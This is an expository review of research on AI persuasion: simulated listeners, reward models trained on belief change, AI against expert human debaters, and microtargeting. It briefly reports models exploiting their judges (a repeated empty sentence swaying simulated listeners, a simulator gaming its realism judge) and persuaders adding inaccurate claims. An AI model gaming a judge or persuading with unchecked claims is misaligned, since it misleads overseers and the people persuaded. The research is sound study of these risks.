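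The researchers then tried several persuaders on simulated listeners. One offered no arguments and just repeated a sentence such as "This proposition is true", followed by the claim. This moved an ordinary language model playing the listener 7.6 points more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, the repeated sentence moved the simulated listener by 89 points, while GPT-5 moved it by less than one. Among six persuaders, the one that repeated itself came second, ahead of four leading language models.

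A persuader trained against this listener could learn to persuade it without arguments. Moore and colleagues tried the repeated sentence only on simulated listeners, but people seem very unlikely to find it more convincing than GPT-5. Unlike GPT-4's doubling of every effect, this error changes how the candidates rank, so selecting more aggressively among them would make it worse.

Simulated listeners can also be easier to persuade in one direction than the other. One shifted 92 points towards letting people with felony convictions vote, but did not move when it started from an equally extreme position in favour and the persuader argued against. A developer who saw only the first result would think the persuader had found an exceptionally good argument.

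Moore and colleagues built an alternative listener around a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs with probabilities and links between them. For the claim about social media, a related belief might be that short videos reduce people's attention spans. A language model splits each of the persuader's messages into points and estimates which beliefs each point supports and how strongly. A fixed rule then updates the probabilities, and the language model writes a reply that fits them. The repeated sentence moved this listener 6.9 points less than GPT-5's arguments did, and the persuader that used it ranked last with this listener.

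Another language model read the conversations and scored how human the listeners seemed. The Bayesian-network listener scored 81, real people 80 and the ordinary language model 65. It did not help to describe the network to an ordinary language model without using the update rule, so the rule seems to matter. But these scores measure only how human the listeners seemed to a language model.

A more direct test used 76 people who had discussed the same claim. The researchers compared each person's beliefs after the conversation with those of simulated listeners that started from the same beliefs. The average error was 14.3 points for the Bayesian-network listener and 14.5 for the ordinary one. Predicting each person's final beliefs from those of another person with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 15.1. These differences are too small to show that any of the three methods predicts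 better than the others. The Bayesian network's main demonstrated advantage is that empty arguments don't sway it, which would also be the most important property in a listener used to train a persuader.

### Listeners with different ways of reasoning

People also differ in how they respond to evidence. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, gave simulated listeners explicit rules for changing their beliefs, taken from psychology and economics. One of these, Grether's model, can be written for a yes-or-no question as

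new odds = (strength of evidence)^β × (old odds)^α

where the strength of evidence is how many times more likely it is if the answer is yes. When α and β are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 20% chance that a defendant is guilty, then hears evidence that is eight times as likely if he is. By Bayes' rule, she should now think the chance is 67%. If β is 0.5, she underreacts to the evidence and reaches only 41%. If α is 0.5 instead, she gives too little weight to her earlier opinion and reaches 80%.

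The researchers built their persuasion games from trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, with a prosecutor trying to persuade the court to convict. Large language models could follow the different rules when prompted, but small ones needed extra training. Small models trained on listeners with varied rules changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only on Bayesian listeners, including when the listener was GPT-5-mini. Varying the surrogates therefore helped, much as averaging over several networks helps an attack on images. However, the target was again a language model, and the rules describe how people weigh evidence, not whether they find it credible.

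Others have tried to make the language model itself behave more like a person. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary chatbots make poor stand-ins because companies train them to be helpful, which leaves them too agreeable and too similar to one another. They took a model without this training and used 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets to teach it how people talk and behave. The resulting model wrote shorter sentences and sounded less like an assistant. In a test of how simulated users react to an AI agent, it scored 93.2, compared with 93.5 for real users.

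However, that test does not measure changes of belief. Across 23 tests of different kinds, the simulator came first or tied for first on eight, more than any single leading model, but other models beat it on the remaining 15. Zhou and colleagues also found that when a language model judged how realistic the answers were during training, the simulator learned to exploit the judge. They reduced this with programs that detected the tricks. Developing a better simulator therefore raises the same problem as developing a persuader, because both need something to optimise against, which the model can learn to exploit.

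### Checking the judge's opinion against people

Researchers have not agreed on what would show that a simulated person is an adequate substitute for a real one. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes one common approach, which treats simulated and real people as interchangeable once they give similar answers in a related setting. This is risky for a persuader, because optimisation tends to produce arguments unlike those used to compare the simulated people with real ones. A better check is to show real people the same arguments that the simulated people judged.

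Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, had language models write explanations defending wrong, second-best answers to 500 commonsense questions. Three people rated how convincing each answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation. GPT-4's explanations raised the average rating from 2.96 to 3.53, while those from two other models raised it by 0.1 or less. Three language models also served as judges, and two of them gave higher ratings on average after the explanations.

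For individual explanations, though, none of the judges' ratings correlated significantly with people's. With 500 questions, a correlation of about 0.1 would normally be significant, so the measured correlations were probably below that. A persuader that used one of these judges to choose among 12 explanations would then raise people's average rating by less than about 0.16 standard deviations.

The people also agreed poorly with one another, which would make any real correlation look weaker. If three quarters of the variation in their average ratings was noise, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as 0.1. The judges disagreed among themselves too, and on another task one judge gave every explanation the same rating, so its ratings couldn't help choose between explanations. All three judges were early models, so current ones may do better.

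*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the full method. Judges had to answer questions about science-fiction stories that they couldn't read. Sometimes a single adviser with access to the story argued for one of two possible answers, and the answer it argued for was correct half the time. At other times, two advisers debated, one for each answer. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the arguments, and a second copy of it, prompted to predict what would persuade a judge, picked the best of 16 candidate arguments. The table shows how often the judges chose the correct answer.

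| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Two advisers debating | 76% | 88% |

A judge who always believed a single adviser would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 54% of the time, so it accepted correct answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones, while the gap for people was 56 points. A persuader that tested its defenses of wrong answers on the model judge would therefore have greatly overestimated how easily it could mislead these people.

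Choosing from more candidate arguments made single advisers more persuasive to model judges, especially when the advisers were defending the wrong answer, so the judges became less accurate. In debates, more persuasive advisers made the model judges more accurate, because the side with the correct answer gained more. The human judges heard only heavily selected arguments, so their results can't show how much selection affected them or whether it affected them as it did the model judges.

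The model judges had weaknesses that the human judges mostly lacked. They were overconfident, while people were underconfident. They also preferred longer arguments even when these were worse, and often changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. To reduce these last two problems, Khan and colleagues limited the length of arguments and ran each model judgment in both orders. Without the length limit, a persuader would have used part of its search to find longer arguments, which people might not have found more convincing.

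The human judges had a tool that readers usually lack. It checked every quotation against the story and marked the genuine ones, so an adviser could not pass off an invented line as real. When the researchers removed quotations, model judges became less accurate because advisers could lie more easily. The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment had no quotation checker, which may be one reason they accepted so many wrong answers.

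## Do today's most persuasive systems win by modelling their listeners?

The most persuasive systems tested on people seem to win mostly by making many more factual claims than a human persuader can type in the same time, rather than by modelling their listeners. Choosing replies with a model of how listeners change their minds can make a system more persuasive, but so far it has added a few points at most, and the experiments have done little searching for replies that score well on such models.

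### A reward model trained on changes of belief

Ratings are a poor guide to what changes people's minds, so a persuader would do better to train its reward model on belief change. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran three experiments in which 19 language models argued with British adults about 707 political issues. About 42,000 people took part, many more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

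The training data were 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, all with known results. The researchers cut each conversation off after the first turn, the second, and so on, and trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model to predict the final belief change from the unfinished conversation. They also trained it to predict the listener's next message, whether the listener would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation. The researchers added these tasks to stop the model from learning chance patterns in the data.

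In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies each time a participant sent a message. The participant saw only the one that the reward model predicted would change their opinion most. This is called best-of-n selection. With 12 candidates per turn, the reward model scored about 84 replies in a typical seven-turn conversation.

| Persuading models | Candidates per turn | Change in persuasive effect |
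|---|---|---|
| Open models (two sizes of Llama 3.1), second experiment | 12 | +2.32 points |
| Commercial models, second experiment | 12 | −0.08 points (not significant) |
| Commercial models, third experiment | 20 | +0.80 points |

Without the reward model, the open models shifted opinion by 7.3 points, so selection made them about a third more persuasive. The commercial models, which included GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, started at 9.8 points and gained 0.63 on average across the two experiments. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the smaller Llama model improved by about 3 points, from 6 to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

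The researchers also trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points, which was not significant.

Commercial models may have gained less because their replies were more alike, which left the reward model less to choose between.

For the same reason, Hackenburg and colleagues think the gain for open models is probably a lower bound. In each conversation, they gave the persuading model one of eight prompts at random, such as an instruction to tell stories or present evidence, and all the candidate replies came from that prompt. The reward model could therefore choose between two stories but not between a story and a statistic. Letting it choose across prompts would give it more varied replies, and generating more candidates could also help, up to a point.

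Selection slightly reduced accuracy. The researchers used one language model to extract factual claims from the conversations and another, with web search, to score each claim from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. With the reward model, the open models made 1.15 more claims per conversation, and the share of claims that scored above 50 fell by 2.22 percentage points. Imitating successful conversations raised that share by 4.89 points but did not make the models significantly more persuasive.

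Since policy questions have no answer key, the experiment can't show how often participants ended up with a false belief.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. Each participant exchanged typed messages about one of ten British policy questions with a randomly assigned AI system or human, without being told which. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to persuade with facts and evidence.

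| Human persuaders | Belief change they produced | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters with AI systems in the same study, while the other rows use an average for AI across studies. The uncoached debaters were 6.0 points behind those same AI systems.

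The AI faced strong human opponents. The debaters included four world champions. They voted on which policies to argue about, did about eight hours of paid research, and earned more the closer they came to the AI's results. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In the first two studies, the researchers also estimated each person's persuasiveness separately, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's average.

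The rules put the human persuaders at some disadvantage, because the persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Both rules kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a campaign worker with a file of ready-made answers might have done better.

### Coaching the debaters

The coaching gave debaters the kind of feedback a black-box attacker wants. Over two four-hour sessions, they could read transcripts of their earlier conversations, each marked with how far the other person's opinion had moved. They could also talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

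Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant, although the true improvement could have been as large as 2.5 points.

The feedback probably contained too little information to show the debaters which tactics worked. Each debater had held about 18 conversations in the first study. Suppose people's final ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for their initial opinions. A debater who had tried each of two approaches in nine conversations could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more, far larger than any plausible difference between two tactics. The reward model in the 2025 experiments learned from about 3,000 times as many conversations. The debaters could learn more from the AI's example, but they had little chance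 of copying replies several times as long as their own.

### Slowing the AI down

The debaters originally took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To find out how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 55 words.

When the AI was slowed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed one. People talked to both versions for about the same number of turns, so the unrestricted AI's advantage did not come from keeping them engaged for more exchanges.

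The restriction also cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Listeners rated the slowed AI's arguments about 12 points weaker out of 100. Their ratings of how much they had learned fell by the same amount, and their ratings of how well it had understood them fell by about 7 points. If the AI had been winning mainly by making people feel understood, one might have expected that last rating to fall the most. But a 55-word reply has less room to answer what a listener has just said, so this experiment alone can't separate the effect of the number of claims from the effect of how well they suited the listener.

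### Months later

Most of the effect had faded by September 2026, when 2,782 participants rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points but was still statistically significant.

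About a seventh of the AI's persuasive effect lasted, at least as large a share as for the human persuaders. If the AI had simply overwhelmed people with claims before they could think of objections, its effect might have faded faster than the humans' did, because psychologists often find that opinions formed without much scrutiny don't last as long.

The reward model in the 2025 experiments learned to predict people's opinions immediately after a conversation. Because persuasive effects fade, the replies that do best by that measure may not have the most lasting effect. Training for lasting effects would require asking the same people for their opinions again months later.

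### Many claims instead of the right one

These results support the view that AI persuades so well because it can mention dozens of facts, any of which might change the listener's mind. It then doesn't need a detailed model of her to pick the one fact that would. If each claim has a 5% chance of changing her mind, five claims give a 23% chance that at least one works, and 37 claims give an 85% chance.

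Hackenburg and colleagues list this as one possible explanation. The others are that every claim adds a little to the persuasive effect, and that people take many arguments as a sign of a strong case. None of the three requires the persuader to know much about the listener.

In the 2026 comparison, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. After the researchers adjusted for it, the difference between AI and people was small and not statistically significant. In the 2025 experiments, the most effective of the eight prompts told models to present facts and evidence. It shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

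Attempts to understand the listener did less well. One of the eight prompts, which told the model to draw out people's views and listen before arguing, performed significantly worse than the plain instruction. Giving models information about the listener added less than a point. In the first two studies of the 2026 comparison, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

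### Persuading without asking

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly, using a game in which a persuader has to know what the listener knows and wants. There are three proposals, A, B and C, and each affects three things. In a game about AI policy, for example, a proposal might speed up development but reduce public trust. The persuader wants the listener to choose A and knows all nine effects. The listener knows only five of them and starts out preferring C. She would choose B if she learned everything, but A if she learned only two particular facts, so the persuader has to work out which facts to reveal and which to keep back.

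In the first experiment, the listener was a program that responded only to relevant facts and answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. OpenAI's o3 won 65% of games when it could see the program's information and preferences, but 6% when it had to ask about them, no better than revealing facts at random. Human persuaders won 22% of games when they could see this information and 29% when they had to ask.

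The results changed when the listeners were people. The table covers the games where the persuader could not see what the listener knew or valued.

| Listener | o3 won | Human persuaders won | Questions asked per game (o3 / people) | Facts revealed per game (o3 / people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 4.7 / 6.1 | 5.3 / 2.5 |
| Person playing a role | 51% | 34% | 0.4 / 1.6 | 4.4 / 1.9 |
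| Person with their own values | 43% | 37% | 0.6 / 1.3 | 5.1 / 2.6 |

When persuading people, o3 hardly asked what they knew or wanted. It revealed about twice as many facts as human persuaders did, and did at least as well. The researchers also calculated that the program, given the same facts o3 gave the role-playing listeners, would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of those games.

But a persuader that asks few questions can still learn about the listener, because people volunteer information. Someone who asks what a plan would do for technological progress has revealed what she cares about. The program was also unusually hard to persuade, because it always kept its first choice when two proposals looked equally good. A person might agree to the persuader's proposal in that case.

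These listeners were not easy to fool either. When people playing a role chose differently from the program, their choice almost always served their assigned values at least as well. The game shows that o3 could win people's agreement without investigating much, but not that it led them into mistakes.

When o3 could see how listeners with their own values had answered a survey, its success rate rose from 43% to 94%. This suggests that o3 can use a description of the listener well but is poor at obtaining one. The evidence is thin, though. One condition had only 18 games and the other 23, and the difference was no longer significant when Moore and colleagues included games they had excluded because of the listener's first choice. Also, o3 dates from April 2025, and newer models may be better at planning what to ask.

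### Where the number of claims falls short

Persuasion seems to depend on more than the number of claims. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points of extra belief change across the eight prompts. At that rate, the 1.15 extra claims that the reward model added for open models would explain only about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. The estimate is rough because the prompts also differed in other ways, and an extra claim may add more when a model makes few. Even so, the reward model was probably also selecting better claims, or better ways of presenting them.

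In the other case, the coached debaters made 54% more claims after coaching, an increase of about 1.6 per conversation, which implies a new total of between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 and only tied with them, even though a similar proportional increase, from 12 claims to 37, added 4.2 points to the AI's persuasive effect. The debaters evidently got more out of each claim, perhaps because they chose claims that suited the listener or explained them better. An AI that could do the same at full speed might be considerably more persuasive than any system in these experiments.

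The number of claims is also not really a rival explanation to learning from people, because making many claims is one of the things a persuader learns from them. The AI systems that beat the debaters used the facts-and-evidence prompt because the 2025 experiments had tested eight prompts on thousands of people and found that one best for changing opinions. The reward model also chose replies that contained more factual claims, without being told to favour them. "People are moved by many facts" is a crude model of human judgment, but it works on a large number of people.

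### Accurate and inaccurate claims

Listeners in the 2026 comparison could barely tell when claims were inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only weakly (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners' sense of having learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with belief change.

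A reward model trained on belief change therefore does little to penalize false claims, though it does not reward them for being false. To test whether falsehood itself makes a model more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but the model did not become more persuasive.

Inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of making more claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made fewer than 10 claims per conversation with the other prompts and more than 25 with the facts-and-evidence prompt, but the share that was accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests in its summary *How do AI models persuade?* that models may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker material.

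The effect is largest for the combinations of model, prompt and training that the researchers expected to be most persuasive. These produced a shift of 15.9 points, with 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

### How hard anyone has searched

The case against detailed models of the listener rests on experiments that made little attempt to use one. The AI systems in the 2026 comparison relied on a good prompt. The 2025 reward model was based on GPT-4o, which later models have since surpassed, and was used to choose from at most 20 replies at a time, all from one prompt. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, selected from as many as 60,000 candidates and also trained the model that wrote the replies against the reward model.

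In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on text from conspiracy websites to stop it from refusing requests to persuade. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they trained it on pairs of arguments for the same claim to prefer the one that had changed readers' opinions more.

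When 835 people read texts from the different versions or from two comparison sources, the imitation stage increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, and the preference stage added 0.03. This is weak evidence that preference training doesn't work, because with about 167 people per group, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. The preference pairs also came from the same dataset as the arguments in the imitation stage, so the model had little new to learn from them.

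A stronger test would optimise a current model over many rounds against a reward model trained on belief change, and frequently check the results on people. The data for this exist, but Hackenburg and colleagues have published only 24 example transcripts from their comparison, partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with changes of opinion to train a persuasion model.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

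A reward model that predicted opinions perfectly might still be little help to a persuader who wants people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask nearly 15,000 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

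The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. In the first study, the effects on support for a petition and on signing it had a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second, the correlation was 0.18 across eight strategies. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

In the second study, the facts-and-evidence prompt was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy, which let the AI combine all the others. How much people said they had learned predicted changes of opinion very well (a correlation of about 0.86 in both studies) but did not predict signing.

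These correlations are imprecise because there are so few conditions. With 15 conditions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight the range is wider. All eight strategies also worked fairly well for signing, so there were only small differences to predict. The two effects may be moderately related, but a persuader could not safely assume that they are.

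One reason for the gap is that opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A reward model trained on changes of opinion would learn what works on non-supporters but very little about supporters, who have little room to change their opinion but may only need a reason to sign today.

AI can still outperform people at prompting action if it has a suitable strategy. In the last study of the 2026 comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve, an approach that had already worked well for prompting action. Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation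 decision four and a half months later.

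## Do persuasive arguments carry over from one person to another?

An argument that persuades one group of people usually moves other groups in the same direction, and it probably keeps much of its advantage over other arguments. But no known argument works on nearly everyone. These three claims are separate. If an argument raises average support for a higher minimum wage by 5 points among both Democrats and Republicans, another argument might still be more persuasive than it among Republicans and less persuasive among Democrats. The 5-point average could also come from everyone moving 5 points, or from one person in ten moving 50 points and the rest not moving.

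A persuader that tests its arguments on other people depends mostly on whether arguments rank in the same order for different people.

### A model of who responds to what

A simple model splits an argument's effect on one person into four parts:

effect = average + argument + person + interaction

The average is the same for everyone. The argument term is how much more or less persuasive this argument is than others, and the person term is how easy the person is to persuade in general. The interaction is how much better or worse this argument works on that person than the other three parts predict. For example, a story about a struggling waiter might be a weak argument for most people but a strong one for someone who used to wait tables.

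The person term doesn't affect which argument to choose, because it raises or lowers all of them equally. Suppose the argument terms have a standard deviation of σₐ and the interactions a standard deviation of σᵢ, and all the terms are independent and normally distributed. Across many arguments, the effects on two people then have a correlation of

r = σₐ² / (σₐ² + σᵢ²)

If arguments have a standard deviation of 2 points and interactions have a standard deviation of 1, r is 4/5, or 0.8. A persuader that chooses the best of 12 arguments for the average person gains 1.63 × 2, or about 3.3 points, over a typical argument. With perfect knowledge of the individual, it could also account for the interactions, which would raise the standard deviation to √5 and the gain to about 3.6 points.

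| Variation between arguments | Interactions | Correlation between two people | Gain, best of 12 for the average person | Gain, best of 12 for the individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0 | 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |

Perfect knowledge of a person multiplies the gain from selecting arguments by 1/√r, so personalisation can't add much if arguments transfer well from one person to another.

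Real persuaders have incomplete information about people. If a persuader's data predict a share k of the variation in interactions, the gain from choosing among n arguments is E(n)√(σₐ² + kσᵢ²). In the example with a correlation of 0.8, data that predicted a tenth of the variation in interactions would add only 0.04 points to the gain.

An argument can transfer well and still fail to persuade many people. Suppose a typical argument moves people by 5 points on average, but people's general persuadability has a standard deviation of 8 points. With the same correlation of 0.8, the best of 12 arguments would move people by 8.3 points on average, yet about 15% of people would not move or would move the wrong way. This share may be larger in practice, since about half of the people who argued with GPT-5 in the experiment by Moore, Goodman and colleagues barely changed their ratings.

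### Why interactions are hard to measure

When a person hears one argument, researchers learn what she thinks afterwards, but not what she would have thought after a different argument or none. If her opinion rises 10 points more than average, she may be easy to persuade, the argument may suit her, or she may have answered carelessly. Researchers can't tell which from one rating. Giving her a second argument wouldn't tell them either, because she would already have heard the first.

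If people respond differently to an argument, opinions should be more spread out among those who heard it than among those who didn't, but the difference is very small. Suppose opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points and responses to the argument have a standard deviation of 1 point, independent of starting opinion. The standard deviation of opinions then grows from 25 to 25.02 points. Reliably detecting that increase would take about 12 million people in each group.

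*Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025) reassesses the impact of television debates by estimating an upper limit on the share of people a debate persuades. Among viewers whose behaviour still had room to change, the limit was about 3.4%, although the margin of error extends to nearly 8%. The limit was 4.8% for younger viewers and 2.1% for older ones.

Researchers can measure interactions with a trait they have recorded, such as party, but this also takes a lot of people. In a sample split equally between Democrats and Republicans, the gap between two arguments might be larger among Democrats. Detecting that difference between the parties takes four times as many people as detecting an overall gap of the same size. If the difference is half as large as the overall gap, it takes 16 times as many.

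*How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed Swayable's tests of 617 campaign ads, which had more than 500,000 respondents, or about 800 per ad. Suppose one ad's advantage over another differs by 1 point between two parties' supporters. Detecting that difference would take about 39,000 people per ad, given the standard deviation of 25 points assumed earlier. Pooling many ads could reveal how large such differences typically are, but not which ad to show to whom.

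A more practical approach is to give a persuader personal information and check whether it becomes more persuasive. This measures only the part of the interaction that the information reveals and the persuader can use.

### Groups usually move together

Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues from many randomised experiments on Americans that arguments almost never strengthen the opposite view in people who dislike their conclusions, as they could if people twisted evidence to fit what they want to believe. People of different parties, ages, races and levels of education typically move towards an argument's conclusion, by something like 5 percentage points after reading an article or watching an ad. Ten days later, a third to a half of the effect remains.

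In one of these experiments, participants read a newspaper article by Rand Paul, a Republican senator, arguing for a flat income tax. They then rated their support for one on a seven-point scale, as did a control group that had not read the article.

| Participants | Effect on Republicans | Effect on Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 860 online workers | +1.13 points | +0.54 points |
| 518 policy professionals | +0.52 | +0.29 |

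All four groups moved towards a flat tax, but Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats. Coppock considers the effects similar for practical purposes, and they are if the concern is backlash, since every group moved in the same direction. The difference in size might still matter to a persuader, because among online workers it is too large to attribute easily to chance. The estimate for Democratic professionals is also too imprecise to rule out no effect.

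Coppock's claim applies to facts and arguments, but not to group cues, which are messages about who supports what. Learning that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually raises support for it among Republican voters and lowers it among Democratic voters. Many real messages contain both an argument and a group cue. Paul's article, for example, named his party.

*Disagreement Spillovers* (2024) found that adding an irrelevant opinion to a message can make it less persuasive to readers who disagree with that opinion. It tested messages for and against joining the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, some of which also took a position on abortion. Adding a pro-life position to a message in favour of the agreement lowered support for the agreement by 14.5 percentage points among pro-choice readers. Adding a pro-choice position lowered it by 12.2 points among pro-life readers. In both cases,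 readers who shared the added position responded about the same as to the message without it.

Experiments with chatbots also show little sign of backlash. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied in 2025, people shifted by an average of 9.4 points overall, and those who had initially disagreed with the chatbot's position shifted by an average of 15.2 points. Opponents had more room to move, which probably explains part of the difference. In the 2026 comparison with expert persuaders, the AI's advantage was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups.

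### Do different people rank arguments alike?

The evidence on ranking is weaker. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), annotators of different politics, ages and genders produced nearly the same persuasiveness rankings. Right-leaning annotators differed most from the rest, and agreement fell somewhat with age. However, the study compared each group with all annotators, including that group's own members, so some of the agreement was automatic. The rankings also show what people found persuasive, which is a poor guide to what changes their minds.

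A better test is to choose ads using one set of people and show them to another. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues did this in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), which MIT News describes. They showed video ads about an immigration bill or a universal basic income to more than 23,000 Americans, and trained a model on the results to predict which ad would work best on a person with given characteristics. They then showed more than 5,000 new people a randomly chosen ad, the ad that had done best overall, or the ad the model picked for them.

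Ads matched to one characteristic, such as party, were 70% more persuasive than the best single ad. If the best single ad raised support by 3 points, a matched ad would raise it by about 5. This suggests that different groups rank ads somewhat differently. But matching on up to four characteristics, including age and moral values, worked no better than matching on one. The differences between people may mostly follow one broad division, or 23,000 people may have been too few to detect finer differences.

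The benefit of targeting also varied a lot by issue. On immigration, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, targeting was more than twice as persuasive as the best single message. The benefits were even smaller in a second experiment, which tested a less common campaign situation.

More detailed data helped in another setting. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* estimated how messages about saving energy would affect people's choice of light bulbs. With 20 facts about each consumer, targeting lowered the average energy intensity of their choices to 1.84, compared with 1.88 for the best single message. With only ten facts, the improvement was just 0.01. An analysis limited to four characteristics could have missed most of the benefit.

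Interactions may also be concentrated in certain people. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, used one group's responses to five ads against Joe Biden to choose ads for others. The targeted ads beat random ones by 8.7 points among voters aligned with neither party, but by almost nothing among partisans. This comparison favours targeting more than Tappin and colleagues' does, because some of the 8.7 points may come from avoiding bad ads. A persuader could get that part of the gain by showing everyone the best ad.

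### What personal data add

Tappin and colleagues chose among finished ads, but a language model can write a new message for each person. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest test of whether this helps, using three ways of giving a chatbot information about its listener. The first put the person's initial opinion and her explanation of it into the chatbot's instructions. The second trained the chatbot on conversations labelled with these and nine further details, including age, gender and party. The third gave the same information to the reward model that picked the chatbot's replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

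The 0.43-point gain is about a twentieth of the average effect, but it doesn't show that interactions between person and argument are small. Suppose the chatbot were choosing the best of 12 arguments whose average effects vary by 2 points. It could gain 0.43 points if the interactions were about 1 point and it could predict them perfectly, or if they were 4 points and its information predicted only 7% of their variation.

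The chatbot without personal data could still adapt to people, because they told it their objections as they talked. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Some of this advantage may come from adapting to the listener, although the conversations also had room for more material. So the 0.43 points measure what the chatbot gained from knowing about people in advance, beyond whatever it learned by talking to them.

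Other political experiments have found no clear benefit from tailoring messages to the reader. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 ten attributes of each reader. Its messages changed opinions, but the tailored ones were no more persuasive than the others. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, AI messages shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat a single generic message.

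Most studies are too small to detect a 0.43-point gain from personalisation. If people's final ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for their initial opinions, detecting it reliably would take about 19,000 people with personalisation and 19,000 without. Hackenburg and colleagues had more than 91,000 conversations. Most other studies had a few hundred or a few thousand people.

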